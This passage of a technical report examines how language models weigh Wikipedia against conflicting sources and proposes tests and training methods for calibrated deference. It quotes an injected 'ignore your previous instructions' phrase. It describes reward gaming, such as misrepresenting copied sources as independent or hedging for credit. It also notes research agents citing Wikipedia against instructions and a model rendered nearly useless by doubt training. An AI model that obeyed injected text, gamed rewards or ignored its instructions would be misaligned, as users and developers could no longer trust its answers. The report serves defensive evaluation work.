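A builder can also test whether a model misjudges Wikipedia's reliability or fails to act on its own estimate. Suppose a certain kind of statement is right 95% of the time. If the model estimates 70%, it has misjudged the source, and giving it the measured figure may be enough. If it estimates 95% but, without good reason, follows such statements only 60% of the time, the figure won't help, and the builder should use ordinary software to weigh the sources or change the model's training.

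Models can use a source's track record when they see one. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models read a log of two villagers' forecasts of a river's level. One villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models then rated new forecasts higher when they came from the more accurate villager, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Nobody has tested whether showing models a similar log of Wikipedia's record would work better than giving them only its name.

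Learn2Discern also sorts results by whether the model's first answer was right. Models started with a correct answer and kept it in 28.3% of all trials, and started with a correct answer but abandoned it in 8.2%. In the remaining trials, they started with a wrong answer. They then moved toward the truth in 21.3% of all trials, moved away from it in 22.1%, and didn't change their answer in 20.1%. The test is harsher than ordinary use because the researchers made most claims by multiplying the true number by a third, a half, two or three.

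### Why Wikipedia can't be the answer key

If a test uses Wikipedia as its answer key, a model that always defers to Wikipedia gets a perfect score, and one that catches a mistake loses a point. Test designers may be tempted to use it anyway because it is free, broad and already written.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared articles written by AI research agents with Wikipedia's own articles on the same 100 subjects. The Wikipedia articles were all new in 2025, which limited overlap with training data, and had passed the review for a "good article" rating. Between 7.6% and 24.7% of the agents' statements conflicted with the Wikipedia articles. The paper calls these conflicts "explicit falsehoods".

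Some of these conflicts may be due to Wikipedia's mistakes. Suppose the articles are right 97% of the time and an agent 95%, their errors are independent, and they give different answers when both are wrong. They would conflict on 7.9% of facts, close to the lowest rate in the study, and the agent would be right in 36% of those conflicts. If the articles were instead right 99% of the time and the agent 93%, the conflict rate would be the same, but the agent would be right in only 12% of the conflicts. We therefore can't tell from the conflict rate alone how often the agent is right when it disagrees with Wikipedia.

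A "good article" rating doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the Bicholim hoax held one too. The rating requires an article to be stable, meaning free of edit wars, but Wang and colleagues didn't score stability because they considered it not applicable offline. They also saved every article on December 15, 2025, so any bad edit that was live that day became part of the answer key. The contradictions in FEVEROUS and other datasets built from Wikipedia are a related problem.

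The agents weren't fully independent of the answer key either. Their instructions prohibited reading Wikipedia, but Perplexity's agent cited the article it was supposed to match for 34% of its statements, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so for 23%. The researchers removed those statements before measuring how many of Wikipedia's facts each agent had found, but this wouldn't catch a statement from a website that had copied the article.

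Wiki Live Challenge is still useful for its main purpose, comparing how much agents find and how well they write. Using it to test deference would require checking each conflict against sources outside Wikipedia.

### A test built from page versions

A better test can use Wikipedia's revision history, which contains real examples of most of the problems in this report. Each row of the table is a group of cases. The vandalism window is the time between a malicious edit and its revert.

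| Group | Versions of each case | Right response | Matched case where the page is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | The page before, during and after the vandalism window | The true answer each time | A new account has just added a true fact without a source |
| Edit war | The page with each side's wording | The same answer from both versions, with both positions if the dispute is real | Vandals caused all the reverts, and the fact is settled |
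| Laundered claim | A false claim, three articles that copied it and one independent source, with the claim's origin visible or hidden | The independent source's answer when the origin is visible | Three articles that did their own reporting agree with the page |
| Outdated page | A page from before a change and an official record from after it | The new answer, with its date | A current page and an older record |

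Without the matched cases, a model could pass by distrusting every recent edit or by always choosing the official record. The laundered claim needs different scoring when its origin is hidden, because the model can't know that the articles are copies. The builder should instead compare the probability the model gives the claim when the origin is hidden with the probability it gives when the origin is revealed. Revealing the origin should lower the probability, but revealing that the reports are independent in the matched case should not lower it.

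For each case, the builder saves the page, its revision history, the cited sources and the relevant search results as they stood at one moment. The system's tools return only these saved copies, because an agent with live web access could find the later correction. The prompt gives the date of the copies as today's date. Running each case again with only the page text shows how much the other evidence helps. Any false statements the builder adds should go only in the saved copies, never in the live encyclopedia.

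#### Establishing the truth

Two people should independently research each answer, using sources that don't derive from Wikipedia, and a third should settle disagreements. They should record the evidence and the date for which the answer holds. They shouldn't treat a revert as proof that an edit was false. For questions taken from edit wars, they first have to decide whether the question has an answer.

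If test builders plant the errors themselves, they can establish the truth more easily, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Test builders should include both kinds and report the results separately. Many of the planted errors should be as small as Wikipedia's off-by-one dates.

#### Avoiding overlap with training data

A model's training data may have included the article, the false edit or news coverage of the hoax. The Altman case is now too well known for a fair test of newer models. Lai and Huang (2026) address part of this problem in *FutureBench*. They first ask each model 3,629 questions about dated events without any passage, to find out which ones it can already answer. They then ask again with a passage that supports the true answer, one that supports a false answer, and one that contains neither.

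Some of the events happened before the models' training cutoffs and others after, and the test needs both. With a false passage and an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 42.7% of the time for earlier events and 92.0% for later ones, where it usually had no memory to compare with the passage. A test that used only later events would measure how models behave when they don't know about an event, and would miss conflicts between the passage and what the model remembers.

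The builder can also test models on obscure statistics. Ashkinaze and colleagues took questions from long-running surveys and World Bank data, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984, because models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. The builder should keep some cases private and add new ones every few months. Lai and Huang recommend reporting results on the old and new questions separately, since the average could otherwise change just because the new questions are easier or harder.

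#### Scoring

Each answer gets one of four FutureBench labels: correct, adopts the planted falsehood, abstains, or other error. From these labels the builder can calculate all the measures above except calibration error and the Brier score, which need the system's stated probabilities. Counting the pairs in which the system handles both the false page and its matched true page correctly also helps, because a system that follows every page or rejects every page scores zero.

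A model can both repeat a false passage and fail to use a true one on the same question. When Lai and Huang told models to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain, GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers about earlier events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it abstained. Under the ordinary prompt, it had answered 958 questions correctly with both passages. Under the new prompt, it repeated the false passage and abstained on the true one for 186 of them. On a set of later events, giving the passage priority raised the adoption of false answers, and adding the reliability check lowered it again, so the priority instruction probably caused the harm. A builder should therefore test the exact prompt the product will use.

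The format of an answer can also distort its score. Pham Van and Tran ran long answers from every method through the same extraction software, which had no access to the right answer, and then accepted any name that Wikidata lists for the right answer. If a language model assigns the labels, people should check a sample. In FutureBench, one model both wrote the passages and judged the answers, and a second model's judgments matched its judgments on 92% of 200 responses.

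Edit-war cases need a closer reading, because an answer can name both sides and still misstate one of them. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this reading by splitting an answer into individual claims and comparing each one with every source document. Checking 12 claims against five sources takes 60 comparisons, which is practical for a test but slow for live use.

The test doesn't have to be huge, but small differences between models will mean little. With 100 cases in a group and an adoption rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and with 400 cases it is about 4. Versions of one page don't count as separate cases, because a model that knows the answer will probably get all of them right.

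## Training a model to defer to the right degree

If a test shows that a model defers too much or too little, its developer can train it further. The training should teach the model to follow the source more likely to be right, rather than to follow each source as often as it is right. In the earlier example of the bridge, the Wikipedia article had a 79% chance of being right and the newspaper 17%. The model should give the article's date every time, or abstain if the stakes are high, and put its confidence at 79%. If it instead gave the article's date in a random 79% of such cases and the newspaper's in the rest, it would be right only 66% of the time (0.79 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.17).

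### What developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default. If a web page contains the words "ignore your previous instructions", the assistant should disregard them unless someone higher in the ranking has told it to obey that page.

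This ranking, which OpenAI calls the core of the document, determines which instructions the assistant should follow, not which claims it should believe. If two pages give different dates for the same bridge, neither has any authority over the assistant, but it still has to choose between the dates. A trainer should teach the model to distinguish obedience from belief, for example by including pages that contain both a correct fact and a malicious instruction.

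OpenAI revised the spec on August 18, 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This applies to a question like "Who will run OpenAI now that Sam Altman is dead?", which assumes a hoax is true. The assistant still needs a way to tell that the premise is false.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment than on "rigid checklists", and mostly explains what Claude should weigh. Anthropic wrote it both for use in training and as a statement of ideals. This approach partly suits source conflicts, because no fixed ranking of sources is best everywhere. But a general preference for judgment doesn't settle how much an hour-old edit should count, and the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested were poor at this kind of judgment. A builder has to supply the detail, preferably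 as worked cases that each give the evidence, the right answer and a reasonable level of confidence.

### Training away the effect of repetition

Some models need training because they respond to the wrong features of the evidence, such as how often a claim is repeated. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied the effect of repetition and then tried to remove it.

The researchers invented 373 people, buildings, products and other subjects, and made 7,440 pairs of fact tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were invented, the models couldn't answer from memory. Each table carried the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account. Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to pick one of the two answers. The researchers measured a source's influence by how much the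 probability of its answer changed when they added the source names. They showed each pair in both orders.

All 13 models favored a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". In the combined ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and people and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both people and social media accounts. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the claims, although the source names were their only basis for choosing.

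Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

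In the first two versions, every model switched to the social media claim. Printing one account's table twice adds no evidence, yet it had nearly as much effect as adding a second account with its own copy. Naming a second account without repeating the table had little effect, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. The result may depend on the task, since copies from a single outlet didn't sway Llama 3.2 in Metales and colleagues' experiment.

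Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking.

#### The two-part loss

Their remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. The original model acts as a teacher and doesn't change. A copy of it, the student, learns to give the same answers whether or not a table appears twice. Training reduces a number called the loss:

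*L* = *λ* × *D*(*T*(*U*) ∥ *S*(*U*)) + (1 − *λ*) × *D*(*T*(*U*) ∥ *S*(*R*)).

*T* and *S* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two answers. *U* is a prompt with each table printed once, and *R* is the same prompt with one table repeated. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the answers, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's, and it is zero when the two sets match. The first part of the loss keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. The second part penalizes the student for changing its answer when text is repeated. The researchers set *λ* to 0.2, so the second part counts four times as much as the first.

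Suppose the teacher gives the agency's answer 70%. The student also gives it 70% on the ordinary prompt, but only 40% when the social media table appears twice. The first part of the loss is therefore zero. The divergence in the second part is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18, which makes the total loss about 0.15. Training pushes the 40% back toward 70%, where the loss is zero.

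The researchers fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, on conflicts between newspapers and private people. They then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts, which it hadn't seen in training, and added a prompt telling it to consider credibility. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
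|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 to 9.6 | 29.6 to 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 to 7.2 | 3.4 to 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first row and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference in the first row, but its preference for government nearly tripled in the second, so the training and the prompt somewhat changed the original ranking.

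This shows that a small model can learn not to count the same text twice, at least in a simple setting. The sources were invented, the facts came in tidy English tables, both answers were equally plausible, and the models had to choose without reasoning first. Real web pages, and the ways models use them, vary in all these respects.

The method also teaches consistency rather than accuracy. If the teacher favors government agencies too much, the student will too. Schuster and colleagues don't present the ranking as ideal, and they argue that no ranking is perfect for every context. A developer who has measured how often Wikipedia is right in a certain kind of conflict could use that figure as the target instead of the teacher's probability. The training data would also need examples of independent sources agreeing, or the model might learn to ignore independent confirmation as well as copied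 claims.

### Learning which answer to keep

A model can also be trained on cases where a page conflicts with its memory and the right answer is known. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TRACE, which builds its training data from debates between models. The model in training first answers a question from memory, then reads a passage and proposes an answer. A stronger model criticizes that answer, and a third model decides when to stop the debate. The debates show where the model abandoned a right answer or accepted a misleading one. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. The trained model answers alone, so users don't wait for a debate.

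The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. In the multi-step questions, a false passage had one wrong step in its chain of facts.

| Method | One-step, true passage | One-step, false passage | Multi-step, true passage | Multi-step, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.7% | 32.3% | 27.7% | 25.9% |
| Passage with an ordinary prompt | 74.4% | 11.3% | 65.7% | 13.5% |
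| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% | 90.9% | 47.6% |

TRACE made the model better both at using true passages and at resisting false ones, so the gain didn't come from blanket distrust. But part of the gain probably has little to do with choosing sources. On multi-step questions with a false passage, the trained model was right far more often than the original model had been from memory, so it wasn't just answering from memory. It may have used the true steps in the passage, or learned to write answers in full. The test required an exact match, and some versions of the model stopped too soon, answering "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States". Leaving out the component that discourages such fragments lowered the average score by 4.1 points, compared with 2.8 for leaving out the debates.

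When given false passages, the two models that Huang and colleagues trained were still wrong about half the time or more. TRACE did best when passages contradicted one another, where Qwen's score rose from 59.5% to 90.6%. On some questions with both useful and distracting passages, another trained method beat TRACE.

*SPARK* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of controls, equal to less than 0.01% of its size, that act on the layers researchers associate with stored facts. For each word the model writes, the controls multiply the contribution of each of these layers by a number that starts at 1. A lower number weakens memory and a higher one strengthens it. The method beat its competitors by up to 3.49% on standard retrieval tasks. The reward compares the whole answer with a reference answer, so if the reference answers always agree with the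 retrieved text, the controls will learn to follow false pages as well as true ones.

TRACE discards any question that neither memory nor the passage can answer, so it can't teach a model to abstain. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) include those questions in *Trust or Abstain?*. They ran four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 69,000 questions each, once from memory and once with a passage, and recorded whether each answer was right. They then trained two small predictors to estimate, from the model's internal numbers, the probability that each answer was correct. The system returns the answer with the higher probability, or abstains if both probabilities are below 50%.

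Right answers scored +1, wrong ones −1 and abstentions 0. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system answered 65% of questions, got 16% of those wrong and scored 43.9 out of 100. The best prompting-only method answered 60%, got 29% of those wrong and scored 25.4. The gap was wider for the other three models. An operator can raise the threshold for medical questions without retraining.

The predictors need access to the model's internals, and the system has to generate and review three lines of reasoning for each side. The predictors' probabilities also reflect the training questions, many of which came with planted falsehoods. A builder would have to recalibrate the probabilities for Wikipedia before relying on a 50% threshold.

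### Rewarding independent sources

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A search agent's reward usually depends only on its final answer, so an agent that cites three copies of one story gets the same reward as an agent that reaches the same answer from two independent sources.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the cited pages all traced back to the same original source. Another 12.5% overlooked a conflict between sources.

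The researchers trained a reward model, a model whose job is to score another model's answers, to make up to six checks in order:

1. The main claim cites a relevant page that exists.
2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. Those pages trace back to at least two evidence roots.
4. The answer acknowledges any conflict among the sources.
5. It combines agreeing sources without overstating them, or says which source takes which side.
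6. If there is a conflict, it weighs the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency.

An answer's grade is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes every check it needs. The reward is (grade − 1)/6. After training, a 4-billion-parameter reward model correctly graded 83.9% of 1,160 test answers, up from 38.3%.

Zhao and colleagues then used it as the only reward to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from fixed search results. On 512 questions, a separate judge's average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

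Much of this gain came from the model learning to cite sources at all. The number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20, while the average grade among the rest rose only from about 3.9 to 4.3. The number of answers that failed the third check, because their sources all traced back to the same original source, rose from 123 to 172, presumably because many answers that once cited nothing now reached that check.

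The reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a developer needs a separate reward for accuracy. And it can encourage a model to misrepresent its sources. If every page on a subject comes from one press release, an honest answer can't get a grade above 3, or a reward of 0.33. A model could get a higher reward by presenting the copies as independent whenever the reward model doesn't detect it. The rule is also too strict for some claims, since an assistant that quotes a court ruling doesn't need a second source for its wording.

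### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also encourage a model to state its confidence honestly. One option is to subtract the Brier score from 1, which gives 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is again the stated probability and *o* the outcome (1 or 0). If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

Only the last term depends on the model's stated probability, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. For a case where the answer is right 80% of the time, the table compares this reward with a simpler one that gives *p* for a right answer and 1 − *p* for a wrong one.

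| Stated confidence | Average Brier reward | Average simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The Brier reward is highest at the honest 80%. The simple reward looks reasonable, but it pays the model most for claiming certainty.

The Brier reward has a loophole if the model also chooses the answer. It could say that George Washington wrote *The Double Helix*, state a confidence of 0%, and receive the full reward. Rewarding accuracy as well, with *o* − (*p* − *o*)², closes the loophole. An honest model then averages *q*², which in the bridge example is 0.62 for the article's date, 0.03 for the newspaper's and zero for a deliberate mistake. The model does best by giving the most probable answer with its true confidence, and ordinary software can decide whether that confidence is high enough to show the answer.

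This arithmetic doesn't show how well the training works in practice.

### Training data from revision histories

Wikipedia's revision history could supply realistic examples for this training, because it contains millions of edits that somebody later reverted. The method below is an untested proposal.

The builder could save each case as in the test built from page versions, leaving out everything from after the chosen moment. The model would have to answer a question about the fact changed by the edit and state its confidence.

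An edit would be provisionally labeled false if editors later reverted it. These labels are easy to collect, but a model trained on them learns to predict what editors will remove, which is an imperfect guide to what is false. Editors also revert some true statements, and in an edit war they revert both versions. A hoax that nobody has noticed would be labeled true.

Checking a sample by hand would show how often reverted and surviving edits are false. Suppose 70% of reverted edits and 5% of surviving ones are false. If the model predicts a 90% chance that an edit will be reverted, the chance that the edit is false is about 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 64%. The two rates will vary by kind of edit, so each kind needs its own sample. Edit wars are best left out unless a person has established whether the disputed claim is true.

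As in that test, the data needs matched cases in which the edit is true. All versions of an article should go into the same set, either training or testing. The model should learn to predict only the desired answers, because learning to predict the text of the saved pages would teach it the hoaxes.

### How training can go wrong

Training a model on conflicts between sources can make it distrust Wikipedia indiscriminately, because the training examples contain far more errors than Wikipedia does. A model that rejects 80% of false statements and 10% of true ones appears to perform well when half the statements are false, but most of the Wikipedia statements it rejected would be true. The developer can use Bayes' rule to adjust the model's confidence to the real error rate. If half the pages in the training set are wrong but 97% are right in actual use, 80% confidence that a page is right should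 rise to more than 99%.

Training a model to express doubt can make it much less accurate. Zhu and colleagues compared their system with R-Tuning, a method that fine-tunes a model on questions it is uncertain about. On one set of conflicts, Llama-3.2-3B was right 0.2% of the time after R-Tuning, compared with 16.8% when the original model answered from memory. The model may have learned to express doubt about nearly everything.

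A model can also learn a shortcut that works only on the training data. If most of the false pages in the data are labeled as Wikipedia, the model can score well by distrusting any page with that label. Zhao and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem while preparing their data. A simple rule based on date format, tidy text and short length picked out 90.5% of the documents they had planted, with no false alarms, so they had to match the planted documents to the surrounding pages before training. They also found emphatic wording in about 81% of their early examples of badly resolved conflicts, so a model could have learned to judge tone instead of reasoning.

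Different source names can also make copies of one story look like independent sources. When Zhao and colleagues defined independence as citing different websites, nearly every answer passed, because copies of one story appear on many sites. Training examples should put the same source name on both true and false text, and should include copies of the same text under different names.

Rewards can teach a model to hedge. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "sources differ" earns half a point because it sounds careful. Choosing an answer then has a higher expected score than hedging only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right, so the model would decline to choose in many cases where one side is clearly more likely. Graders can avoid this by giving no credit for needless doubt, provided they can recognize real disputes.

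People who want to deceive a model can adapt to the rules it has learned. If it accepts any sentence that has stood for two days, they can plant claims on pages that few editors watch. If it requires two independent sources, they can set up two colluding websites. Training the model not to count repetition as evidence still helps, because building two convincing sources takes more work than posting a claim twice. Before release, a developer should pay people who fully know the model's rules to try to fool it. The developer should also keep exact waiting periods and thresholds in separate software, where they are easy to change after an attack.

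### Training compared with changing the retrieval system

Many of these problems can be solved outside the model. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates would also have solved the repetition problem in their experiment, but add that duplicates are harder to find in real collections and that software shouldn't remove them without considering their sources. If a government agency and an anonymous account post the same table, deleting the agency's copy removes the better reason to believe it.

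Changes to retrieval work with any model, including one available only through another company's service. They take effect immediately, and an auditor can inspect them. Fine-tuning requires access to the model, may change its other behavior, and must be repeated for each new model. It is better suited to judgments that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether a footnote supports a sentence or whether two differently worded articles depend on the same interview.

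Training also can't make up for evidence the model never receives. Suppose 99% of the pages a tool returns contain old, settled text that is right 97% of the time, and 1% contain fresh edits that are right half the time. If the tool strips out the dates and the two kinds of text otherwise look alike, even a perfectly trained model can only assign every page about a 96.5% chance of being right. That is almost correct for the old text but far too high for the fresh edits. If the tool included the age of each sentence, the model could learn to assign 97% to the old text and 50% to the fresh edits.

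A builder should start with retrieval, so that the model sees how old each disputed sentence is, which sources are copies of one another, and what the cited sources say. The builder should then train the model on the cases it still gets wrong despite having good evidence.
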